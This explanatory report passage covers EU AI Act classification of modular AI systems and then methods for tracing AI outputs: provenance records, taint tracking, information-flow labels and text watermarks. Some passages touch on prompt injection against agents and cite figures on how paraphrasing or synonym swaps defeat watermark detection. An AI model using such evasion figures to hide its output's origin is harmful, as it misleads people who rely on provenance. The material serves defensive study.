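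BSA's main legal argument concerns Article 25, which already determines who is responsible when a system changes after sale. A company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clinic turned a general text-sorting tool into a ranking tool for nurses, the clinic would become the provider. BSA argues that whoever makes such a change should be solely responsible, and that dividing the responsibility would leave regulators and users unsure whom to hold to account.

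BSA also objects to how the draft treats general-purpose systems. Paragraph 12 treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". BSA replies that no provider of a general-purpose system can technically prevent every high-risk use, and that the test would therefore depend on what a system can do instead of what it is for.

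BSA also considers the terms "genuinely separable" and "contribute to a high-risk purpose" unworkable, and fears that "material influence" could extend to a whole business process or platform. It asks the Commission to align paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 with Article 25 and to delete the sentence about foreseeable uses. It believes changes this large don't belong in guidance.

### The case for the draft

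Without something like paragraph 75, a company could split a high-risk system into parts that each qualify for an exception. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the draft's treatment of modular systems one of its more practically relevant clarifications.

Splitting a system is somewhat harder than this argument suggests. Most hiring systems have a stage that must score or rank people, and the Commission says that scoring and ranking are not narrow procedural tasks, so that stage would be high-risk even without paragraph 75. The other stages would escape that classification, including the one that extracts facts from CVs. If the extraction stage omits a nurse's licence, the ranking stage can put her last even when it works correctly.

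Some systems need no ranking stage. Suppose the clinic buys three AI products that check an applicant's licence, type of degree and years of experience, and each returns only "yes" or "no". A fixed rule in ordinary, non-AI software then rejects anyone with a "no". Each product looks much like the exempt accreditation check, but together they decide who gets an interview. If each wrongly returns "no" for 3% of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, the clinic rejects 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, of qualified applicants, although an assessment of any one product would measure only its 3% error rate.

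Article 25 might not close this gap. The clinic has connected three products that their makers already sell for hiring, so it hasn't clearly changed the purpose of any of them. It may still be the provider of a new system assembled for its own use, but only if the combination is treated as one system, which is the subject of paragraph 75.

### Which parts of each argument hold

The Commission's argument about the combination is stronger than BSA's, but BSA is more convincing on who should be responsible for it. Paragraph 75 can be read as applying to the assembled system, whose provider would be whoever put the parts together. That reading is compatible with Article 25. Paragraph 90 goes further because it changes the risk class of the part itself, apparently even if its maker learns of the combination only later. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation that providers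 assess the intended use before putting a system on the market.

But BSA's worst case is narrower than its paper suggests. Under paragraph 77 of the same draft, a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use can't be high-risk under Annex III. The maker of a speech-to-text program for general office work therefore has no exemption to lose when someone else connects it to a hiring tool. Paragraph 90 matters to makers whose products are already meant for an Annex III use, such as a company that sells CV-extraction software to recruiters. That company has good reason to expect that somebody will rank the applicants afterwards, though it may not know who or how.

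The speech-to-text maker's main concern is paragraph 12, which might bring its program into Annex III if its sales material presents it as suitable for every use. BSA overstates the requirement. The European Commission asks providers to set clear and consistent limits in their instructions, contracts and marketing, but doesn't ask them to make every high-risk use technically impossible. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's own examples promote it. Still, BSA is right that if a provider says nothing about high-risk uses, its system could be classified as high-risk largely because of what it can do.

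Under Article 25, the original provider keeps some responsibility after a new provider takes over. Since the 2026 amendment to the Act, the article has specified the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider owes the new one, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note. It also requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An original provider can apparently avoid the duty to help by stating expressly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. These duties are much lighter than those of the provider of a high-risk system, but they give the clinic a way to find out how the CV-extraction stage performs.

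The final guidelines could address much of both arguments by classifying the combination as a whole and naming the company that assembled it as the provider. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in December 2023, in a data-protection case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused the person a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. On a narrow reading of this rule, SCHUFA had only prepared the decision, which the lender then made.

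The Court rejected that reading. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't, not knowing how the agency had calculated it.

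The judgment lends some support to the Commission's approach, because it made an intermediate output subject to stricter rules on account of what somebody else does with it. But SCHUFA makes scores for lenders to use, so it isn't much like BSA's developer who is caught out by a stranger. The test is also different. Under the GDPR, the lender's actual behaviour matters, and a person who really weighs the case can take the score out of the rule. Under the AI Act, the class follows from the stated purpose and the person makes no difference. (Scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is an Annex III use in its own right, so a system like SCHUFA's doesn't need paragraph 75 to be high-risk.)

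In February 2025 the Court built on this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that produces such scores therefore needs to know which personal data it used for each score and how it used them.

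Someone rating a stage can usefully check the records to see whether later decisions "draw strongly" on its output. If an insurer refuses nearly every scan when the clinic's billing code is "reflux", the code in practice determines the decision. Courts have not yet tested whether the SCHUFA reasoning extends from a credit score to a billing code.

### Status and dates

The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Until then, a provider who relies on an exception for one part of a larger system should record why that part qualifies and which other parts use its output.

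The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The new dates don't depend on when the standards are finished.

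If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose the clinic starts using its CV database in 2027 and connects a ranking stage to it in 2028. This changes the design of the combined system but not of the database itself, so whether the rules apply may again depend on whether the two count as one system.

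## Tracing where an output goes inside one organisation's system

The clinic's ratings so far rest on a list of uses that staff compiled by asking colleagues and drawing arrows. Once the system is in service, the clinic can compare the list with what happens to the notes. If a patient receives a wrong dose, the clinic can trace backward to find the note and recording that the order came from. It can also trace forward from a note to find the drafts, bills and letters produced from it.

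An output inherits its rating from the worst end use it reaches, so rating it requires tracing forward to its uses. The direction of tracing would hardly matter if records were complete. For example, if every order carried the number of its note, the clinic could sort the orders by note and trace them either way. Direction matters a lot when records are incomplete, because someone can work back from a wrong order they have, but not from a letter they don't know exists.

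| Tool | What it records | Backward answer | Forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Which step used and produced which item | Yes | Yes, if every step keeps records |
| Execution traces | The operations in one run, with times | Within the run | Within the run |
| Content lineage | The likely source of each output sentence | Yes, as an estimate | Only by examining every later output |
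| Information-flow labels | A tag copied to whatever comes from the data | The kind of source, or the exact one if the tag includes its number | Yes, wherever a program reads the tag |

### Provenance records

A provenance record is a log of which outputs came from which inputs, what made them and when. A widely used format is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a note. An activity is a process that uses or generates entities, such as one run of the note stage. An agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. (This is a broader sense of "agent" than the AI agents of earlier sections.)

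When a language model is involved, a record that a program read one file and wrote another omits what an investigator would most want to see. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the format with a record for each model call. This record is linked to the prompt, the response, the model's name, provider and settings, and the tool run that relied on the response. A programmer marks each tool with one line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software writes the records while the system runs.

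To find every medication order that relied on a given note, the clinic needs one record for each time a stage or a person turns one item into another. Suppose a patient's visit produces note N17, and the system later reads N17 while writing the note for her next visit, a use the clinic had marked as foreseeable.

| Activity | Agent | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting run 52 | Medication stage | Note N17 | Draft D8 |
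| Signing 31 | Dr Lee | Draft D8 | Order O8 |
| Note-writing run 60 | Note stage | Recording of second visit, note N17 | Note N23 |
| Drafting run 71 | Medication stage | Note N23 | Draft D12 |
| Signing 40 | Dr Shah | Draft D12 | Order O12 |

The clinic first looks for N17 in the "used" column and finds two activities. These generated draft D8 and note N23, so the clinic looks for those next, and repeats the step until it finds nothing new. This leads to two orders, O8 and O12. If the clinic had recorded only which note each draft came from, it would have found O8 but missed O12, because the draft behind O12 came from N23. The clinic can also use the table to trace O12 back to N17 and the recording of the second visit.

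For the medication path, this comes to about 12,000 records a month, with 10,000 for notes and 1,000 each for drafts and signatures, which any database can handle. The hard part is getting every stage, including any that belong to a vendor, to write its records.

The records also supply numbers for the rating. If the clinic assumed that 10% of notes feed medication drafts and the records show 14%, 28 faulty notes a month reach the drafts instead of the expected 20. If an activity in the records matches no row in the list of uses, somebody has found a new use.

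Souza and colleagues tried their method on a metal 3D printing workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the coming layers, and a program scores the options. GPT-4o then chooses one. Its inputs include its earlier choices, so a bad decision at layer 2 can affect every layer above it.

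The paper describes five queries that the records can answer. Three trace backward, for instance from a surprising decision to the prompt and response behind it. One traces forward from a decision to the later layers it influenced. The last traces a faulty decision back to its cause and forward to the results it affected. The evaluation, which the paper calls preliminary, shows that the queries are possible. It includes no figures for how many links the records missed or how much the recording slowed the workflow, so a clinic would have to measure both for itself.

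### What "used" means

In these records, "used" means only that an activity read an item. The system read N17 as an input when it wrote N23, but N23 may contain nothing that depends on N17.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, separates what software can log from what somebody has to infer. Software can log that a step used one item and generated another. A log can't show whether the result would have been different without the first item. That takes an experiment, such as running the step again without it. The clinic could rerun the writing of N23 without N17 and see whether the dose changes. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the clinic would need several runs with N17 and several without. That is too much work for 1,000 drafts a month but reasonable for an order that harmed someone.

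Recording more detail does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues argue that an organisation preparing for audits should keep step-level logs and spend its money on the ability to replay runs, because even a log of every word contains no evidence of dependence. They also regard a model's own account of its sources as the weakest kind of record. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on something in its memory that it never mentions. If the medication stage names the sentence that a dose came from, the clinic should have a program confirm that the sentence exists and contains that dose.

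The overly broad meaning of "used" mostly helps the rater, because a forward search returns every order that could have relied on the note through a recorded item. The rater can later remove orders that did not rely on it, but has nothing to correct if an order is missing from the records.

### Execution traces

Many organisations already keep execution traces so that developers can find out why software is slow or has failed. A trace describes one run of a system as a series of spans, each covering one operation from start to end. OpenTelemetry is a common open standard for traces. According to Boston and colleagues, its conventions for generative AI now define standard spans for model calls and agent operations, and proposals would add tasks and tool calls. With shared definitions, a clinic that buys its stages from different vendors can read all their traces with the same software.

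Two spans that follow each other need not be connected. If the note stage finishes a note at 10:02 and the medication stage starts a draft at 10:03, the draft may belong to another patient whose visit ended at about the same time. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations and record it only as a timestamp.

Traces also cover too short a period for some uses. When a receptionist searches the archive two years after a visit, the search starts a new trace, which is linked to the old one only if the developers stored the note's number in both. If the clinic deletes traces after 30 days, the old one will be gone. The clinic can extend its existing traces by adding the numbers of notes, drafts and orders to the spans and copying those fields into permanent provenance records.

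### Content lineage

Provenance records treat a note as a single item, but a referral letter might take one sentence from a note and the rest from elsewhere. Content lineage links individual sentences to their sources. In a system from Lenovo's security lab, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, do this without access to the inside of the model and without running it again. A separate program watches the session and processes each output sentence in stages:

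1. In every input document, it finds the stretch of text whose words are closest in meaning to those of the sentence.
2. It compares the whole sentence with the best stretch from each document and picks the document with the closest match.
3. It uses the similarity as a confidence score and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. One sentence in a captured session was 66% from a tool's output and 34% from the model.

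Comparing meanings is necessary because language models reword their sources so much. Hou and colleagues applied two standard measures of wording overlap to 71 sentences that a model had written from web pages, and nearly all scored far below the levels at which people normally suspect copying. A clinic that searched its letters for phrases from its notes would probably miss many letters that drew on those notes.

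The researchers then had three other models answer the same ten Chinese questions and checked whether LMLineage correctly identified which of three types of source each sentence came from: the user's question, a web page, or the model itself. It was right for 66% to 79% of the sentences, depending on the model. When they joined the cases into longer sessions, accuracy was 55% to 63%. An AI model helped label the correct answers.

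A simpler method that compares each output sentence with every input sentence did worse, at 41% to 57%. A web page may have thousands of sentences and a question only two or three, so the page is likely to contain the closest match by chance. The clinic would face the same imbalance between a long patient file and a short note.

These results are too weak for the clinic to decide which note caused an order. The test also involved identifying the type of source, which is easier than telling Monday's note from last month's note about the same patient.

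LMLineage traces outputs back to their inputs, but its space-saving feature depends on a forward question, which is whether the agent has stopped using a document. It detected that the first web page had fallen out of use in only three of ten artificial sessions that changed topic halfway, though it never wrongly reported that a current document was out of use. In the other seven sessions, it had attributed the page's content to the user's question from the start, so its records showed no use of the page at all. That mistake is harmless when the aim is to save space, but a rater who relied on such records would conclude that a note had no downstream uses.

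### Information-flow labels

An information-flow label is a tag on data that a program copies to anything derived from that data. The designers choose the sources, where labelled data enters the system, and the sinks, where it could do harm. In the clinic, the note stage could be a source of text labelled "unverified", and signing an order could be a sink. A program at the sink reads the label and can record the arrival, block the data or refer it to a person. Doshi and colleagues built their four tiers of rules on labels like these.

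When a stage combines several inputs, its output takes the strictest label among them. For secrecy, that is the most secret label, so a summary of nine ordinary notes and one restricted note is restricted. For trust, that is the least trusted label, so a draft based on a verified drug list and an unverified note is unverified.

Labels can also follow decisions. *SPA* (2026), which checks an agent's plan against the labels before the plan runs, gives every step that depends on a condition the label of that condition. Suppose the clinic sends an invitation to an eye screening if a note mentions diabetes. The invitation may not contain a word from the note, but the clinic sends it because of the note, so it gets the note's label. A search for copied text would miss this connection. A false diagnosis can lead to an appointment letter in the same way, as probably happened to the man in London.

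A usable set of labels can be small, and *SafeFlow* (2026) has seven by default. Two mark protected sources, such as passwords, four mark risky sinks, such as sending something outside or destroying data, and one marks attempts to override the agent's instructions. The labels stay attached to messages and retrieved text until a written release rule removes them. None of the seven concerns wrong doses, so a clinic would have to add its own labels and rules before using the system. Doshi and colleagues point out that labels take a lot of work to assign by hand and are unreliable if software infers them. They propose that each tool supply labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how much to trust its output, with "unsure" allowed as an answer to some questions.

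Unlike content lineage, labels are designed to move forward. If the label is only "unverified", though, the clinic learns that an unverified note reached an order but not which note. Including the note's number in the label solves this but makes labels grow longer at every stage.

### When everything ends up labelled

The strictest-label rule works well in ordinary software, where a programmer can follow each value through the code. But a language model processes everything in its context together, and any part may affect any word of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, because the only safe assumption for now is that an output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can then quickly become too restrictive.

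If 5% of the clinic's notes are restricted and an assistant reads 20 at random in a session, the chance that at least one is restricted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 notes it is 92%. Once the assistant has read a restricted note, everything it writes in that session is restricted, even unrelated text such as a reminder to order printer paper. Security researchers call this label creep.

The clinic's situation is worse for labels about trust. An AI system writes every note, so every note starts as "unverified", and so does every bill, draft and letter made from a note. A label that appears on all 1,000 drafts can't help anyone choose which to check. Labelling every document "unverified" repeats the mistake of giving every stage the top rating.

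*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of label creep in a simulation that contains no language model. Agents divide a task of 20 tool calls among themselves, and some of the calls bring in sensitive data. Once an agent encounters sensitive data, it keeps the sensitive label and attaches it to everything it sends. The measure is the share of calls that bring in sensitive data or run under the sensitive label.

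The system's layout affected the share of calls that came under the label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a task, sending everything through one central agent put about 5 percentage points more calls under the label than direct connections, and a ring of agents added about 3 points. Adding agents reduced the share, because each agent's separate context keeps some of the data apart, but it also adds connections to monitor. If every agent can connect to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the share. No layout eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

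The share of labelled calls is a proxy for lost usefulness. It can differ from the share of tasks that would fail, because a labelled call may still go ahead if the rules permit it, and a single blocked call can ruin a whole task. Gregory and colleagues leave measurements on real agents to future work. Their results still suggest that the clinic should send notes straight to the medication stage rather than through a coordinating agent that also handles bills and letters.

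Another approach is to stop the planning model from reading the data. It plans the actions, while a second model, which can't use tools, reads the documents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes two systems of this kind. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. In Fides, the planner can read a result, but its context then takes on the result's label, which restricts what it can do afterwards. The clinic could use this design to move notes between stages, but it wouldn't help with drafting, because whatever drafts an order has to read the note. In *SPA*, the output of the model that reads the documents still inherits their labels, so passing text through that model can't make it look more trustworthy.

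The remaining option is to remove labels by rule. The clinic could remove "unverified" from a note once the doctor has confirmed it. The label would then distinguish the drafts that still need attention, but only if the doctor actually reads the notes. The clinic should rely on this rule, like any other check, only as far as test results support it.

### When a label misses a path

The alternative to caution is to copy a label only if the input seems to have influenced the output. This keeps labels rare enough to be useful, but an estimate of influence can be wrong. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which influence escapes notice, all of which could happen in a clinic:

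- The model rewords the source. "Stop the 40 mg tablets" in the note becomes "discontinue current dose" in a letter.
- The source changes a decision without leaving any text behind. Because a note mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft contains a different antibiotic and no reference to the allergy.
- The system stores something in one session and uses it in another, after the program that tracked the labels has stopped.

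Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for all three after a run. It builds a graph from the logs and keeps it between sessions so it can link a stored item to its later use. At each sink, it compares the content's wording and meaning with those of earlier sources. If it finds no match, it replaces or removes the suspected source and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action.

On 400 scenarios based on 20 real agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the paths from a source to a sink, and 92.1% of the paths it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the kinds of influence it looks for. They were also concerned with attackers who plant text for an agent to read, so the figures may not hold for a scribe's ordinary mistakes.

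Even if they held, the tool would miss about one path in 15. The clinic could accept that for bills. For medication orders, it would do better to keep the cautious labels, which include every recorded path, and use estimated influence only to decide which labelled drafts to check first. Since NeuroTaint works after the event, it is better suited to correcting a list of uses than to stopping a wrong order.

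### What existing tools leave out

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works to look for gaps across the whole field. The selection was curated, and 17 of the works had not been peer reviewed, but three of the survey's findings matter to anyone who plans to rate stages using traces.

Few systems both keep detailed records and serve several purposes. For example, one tool may check whether a document supports a claim, while another blocks unsafe tool calls. A clinic that wants to trace a dose, check it and repair any damage it caused will probably have to connect several tools, and part of the trace can be lost at each connection.

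The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries, and none tests the full chain from source documents and tool results through memory to final actions and their repair. There is no agreed measure of how complete a trace is, partly because the missing links don't appear in it. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a tool with a test system that records everything. The clinic can run a simpler test with the 200 notes with planted errors that it sent through its checks, because it knows which draft came from which note. If a forward search finds only 184 of the 200 drafts, the records miss 8% of the drafts on a path the clinic already knew about, and they probably miss more elsewhere.

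Memory is especially poorly covered. The memory systems in the survey at least partly record what they store and retrieve, but none fully handles conflicts between old and new items. The tools that do better monitor the memory from outside during a run, but according to Wang and colleagues, their results don't persist beyond the session. If the note stage keeps last month's dose in memory, the clinic may have no record of where the dose came from or whether anyone has changed it since.

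The third gap is that the descriptions of the surveyed systems don't establish that anyone would notice if the operator edited or deleted part of a trace. Such changes matter a great deal if a patient is harmed and the only trace belongs to the vendor whose stage may be at fault, though they hardly matter when developers debug their own software. The clinic could ask the vendor to send it a copy of each record at the time of the event.

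Copies create a privacy problem because prompts and responses contain patients' notes. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility of protecting only a trace's structure (its items, links and order), so that an auditor can detect a deletion without reading the contents. The clinic's five-row table is already close to this, since it holds numbers and staff names but no medical text.

### Where the trail ends

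All these tools depend on software that detects an event. Wang and colleagues list the possible sources of a trace as instructions, reasoning, retrieval, tools, memory, the agent's surroundings and messages between agents. The list doesn't include a person copying a paragraph from the archive into a letter. The archive can record that she opened the note, but the letter program receives only text from the clipboard.

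The clinic likewise loses track of notes once they are exported. If a manager downloads 3,000 notes as a spreadsheet, the clinic can record one activity that used 3,000 notes and generated one file, but it can't see who opens the file next or what they do with it. The clinic should therefore record every view, print and export as an activity, and label those with no known next step "unknown" in its list of uses. If a forward search finds nothing after that point, it shows only that no further use was recorded. Watermarks or other marks in the text may let the clinic trace the notes a little further.

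People may also act on an output from memory. A doctor may read an AI-written note on Monday and order a drug by hand on Wednesday without reopening the note. No log can connect the note to the order, but the clinic can search for orders that a doctor entered without a draft within two days of opening an AI-written note about the same patient. Suppose it finds 80 in a month. Some of those doctors will have relied on the note and others on the patient or a test result, so the clinic has to ask them. Any orders based on the note belong to an end use of severity 4 that was missing from the list, and if the software check runs only on drafts, it missed them.

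## Tracing content after it leaves the system

A clerk at the clinic pastes three sentences from an AI-written note into a referral letter and sends it to a hospital. The clinic's records stop when she opens the note. To trace the sentences further, the clinic or the vendor of the note stage can look for a mark in the text, study what people send back to the vendor's system, or ask whoever received the letter.

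A finding can change the note stage's rating only if it connects that stage to an end use. Several of these methods show only where a text came from, while others show what people do with AI output in general but not which stage produced it.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. The model normally chooses among them at random, but a statistical watermark makes the choice depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the words match it more often than chance would explain. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes such a system for Claude, the company's family of models, which is a version of the SynthID-Text system that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

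The arithmetic of watermark detection is easiest to follow in an older method, KGW. For each new token, a program uses the previous one to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. If the lists are equally long, 200 tokens of ordinary text will include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 130 green tokens is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, just over the threshold of 4 that *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) used for KGW. A 50-token excerpt with the same share of green tokens is only 2.1 standard deviations above its average, so the detector would miss it.

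Editing a text weakens its watermark by more than the share of words changed. A token still counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, this is true of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of them. The surplus of 30 green tokens shrinks to about 17, and the text falls well below the detection threshold.

OpenAI's tests of its own method, textGrain, had a similar result. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. In a separate test with 400-token passages, it found the watermark in about 92% of the unedited texts. That fell to 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17%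 after it replaced 25%.

Rewriting whole sentences also makes watermarks harder to detect. Tamim and Khan report that in *Watermark under Fire*, a benchmark for attacks on watermarks, moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID from 99.8% to 49.8%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models made up of many specialised parts. Detection fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another after a third model paraphrased the text.

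Tamim and Khan's own results look even worse. The detectors missed 70 of the 90 original texts before any paraphrasing. Of 200 paraphrases of texts that the detectors had recognised, 199 lost the watermark, but those 200 came from at most 20 originals. Tamim and Khan used small models and an open-source copy of SynthID, so their figures are weak evidence about the systems that Google or Anthropic run. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no error rates by mid-August.

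A clinical note is hard to watermark even if nobody edits it, because a watermark needs free choices between words and "40 mg twice a day" offers none. The copied text may also be short. Three sentences might come to 60 tokens, while the shortest passages in OpenAI's published results have 200.

Translation can mislead the clinic about whether AI wrote a letter. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector works poorly on translated text, so a watermarked letter may lose its mark when the hospital translates it. If the hospital translates a letter with Claude, the translation carries Claude's watermark even if a doctor wrote the original.

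Even a perfect detector would reveal little about how an output was used. Claude's watermark doesn't identify the customer or conversation, so the clinic couldn't tell its own note from a paragraph the hospital had written with Claude. Anyone testing the letter would also need a copy of it.

The clinic could add its own watermark by having another model reword each note using a private key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that this works for open-ended prose but poorly for code, where a small change can break the program. Rewording a note could likewise change a dose. A visible line such as "Drafted by AI, note N17" is safer, and it identifies the exact note if the clerk copies the line too.

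### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include AI companies, camera makers and publishers. A program that creates a file writes statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI, ties them to the file cryptographically, and signs them. A certificate links the signature to the signer (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Another program can check the signature and detect tampering.

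*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard lets some parts of a file change without causing the check to fail. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, stresses that a valid signature also doesn't make the content true. For example, a signed PDF of a note with the wrong dose would pass the check.

According to Young and colleagues, Content Credentials for text work only in files that can store them, such as PDFs and Office documents. If the clinic sends a whole note as a signed PDF, the hospital can confirm its source, but if the clerk pastes three sentences from the note into a letter, the credentials stay in the original file.

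Credentials come closer than watermarks to recording use, because each editing program can add an entry about what it changed. But these entries stay with the file when it leaves the clinic, and nobody sends them back. They also cover only edits, so a credential could record that someone at the hospital cropped a page, but not that a doctor chose a treatment after reading it.

Many files lose their credentials after they leave the system. Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had credentials, and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic.

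Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. Five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts that contained AI images or video. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
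| Instagram (images) | 15 of 105 |

These counts cover visible labels, and a platform can read the credentials, show a label and still delete the data. The platforms aren't responsible for every failure. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, noted that Meta didn't seem to be adding credentials to its own generator's output, while LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of the content from OpenAI's models.

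A hospital that converts the clinic's PDF notes into its own format could lose their credentials, just as posting them on TikTok could. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from American and allied security agencies, describes one remedy, the "durable" credential. It adds a watermark and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content, so that a checker can look up the lost record. OpenAI combines credentials with SynthID watermarks for images because the watermark can survive a screenshot and the credentials contain more detail, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

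A vendor could also keep a copy of every output with the customer's account number and compare any text that turns up later with those copies. According to *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026), such records threaten privacy and don't cover open-source tools that people run themselves. Privacy is less of an obstacle for the clinic because it already keeps its notes. It can compare the wording of a suspect letter with the few notes about that patient.

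### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. For systems already on the market in August, providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Cobalt, another law firm, notes that the 2026 amendment postponing the high-risk rules kept the August date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

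According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies can show that they comply through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission finalised on 10 June. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Code doesn't require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, so a vendor that follows it fully may still leave short notes unmarked.

Organisations that use AI have different duties. They must disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI text published on matters of public interest without human review, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. A private medical note is none of these, so the marking duty concerns the clinic's vendor more than the clinic. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says a vendor that builds its scribe on Claude still has to work out its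 own obligations.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to find out what happened to an output. Its marking duty is the same for a recipe and a drug order, so it can't be used to measure severity.

Even a marked note may be hard to check, because access to detectors is often restricted. Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, and to some companies that have to verify their own output. OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case. For other media, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at thirteen providers in August 2026 and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

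### What a developer can learn from its own traffic

Developers can also study how customers use a system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examines tool calls, in which a model has another program do something such as run code or send an email. The researchers sampled 998,481 calls from customers' software. To protect privacy, they had Claude read the calls in their place and score each one for risk, from 1 (no consequences if it goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

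Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard. An estimated 73% of calls seemed to involve a person, but this is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

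For rating a stage, the study's main weakness is what it could not see after each call:

- Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, so it couldn't follow an output from one call to the next.
- It couldn't tell whether an action was real. A trade might be simulated, and many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.
- It couldn't see whether a person reviewed the result later in the customer's own system.

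If the clinic's note stage ran on Claude, its call to save a note might well score 1 or 2, because the call need not include any information showing that the medication stage reads the note. The clinic would then be judging the stage by its apparent risk, without accounting for how the note is used later.

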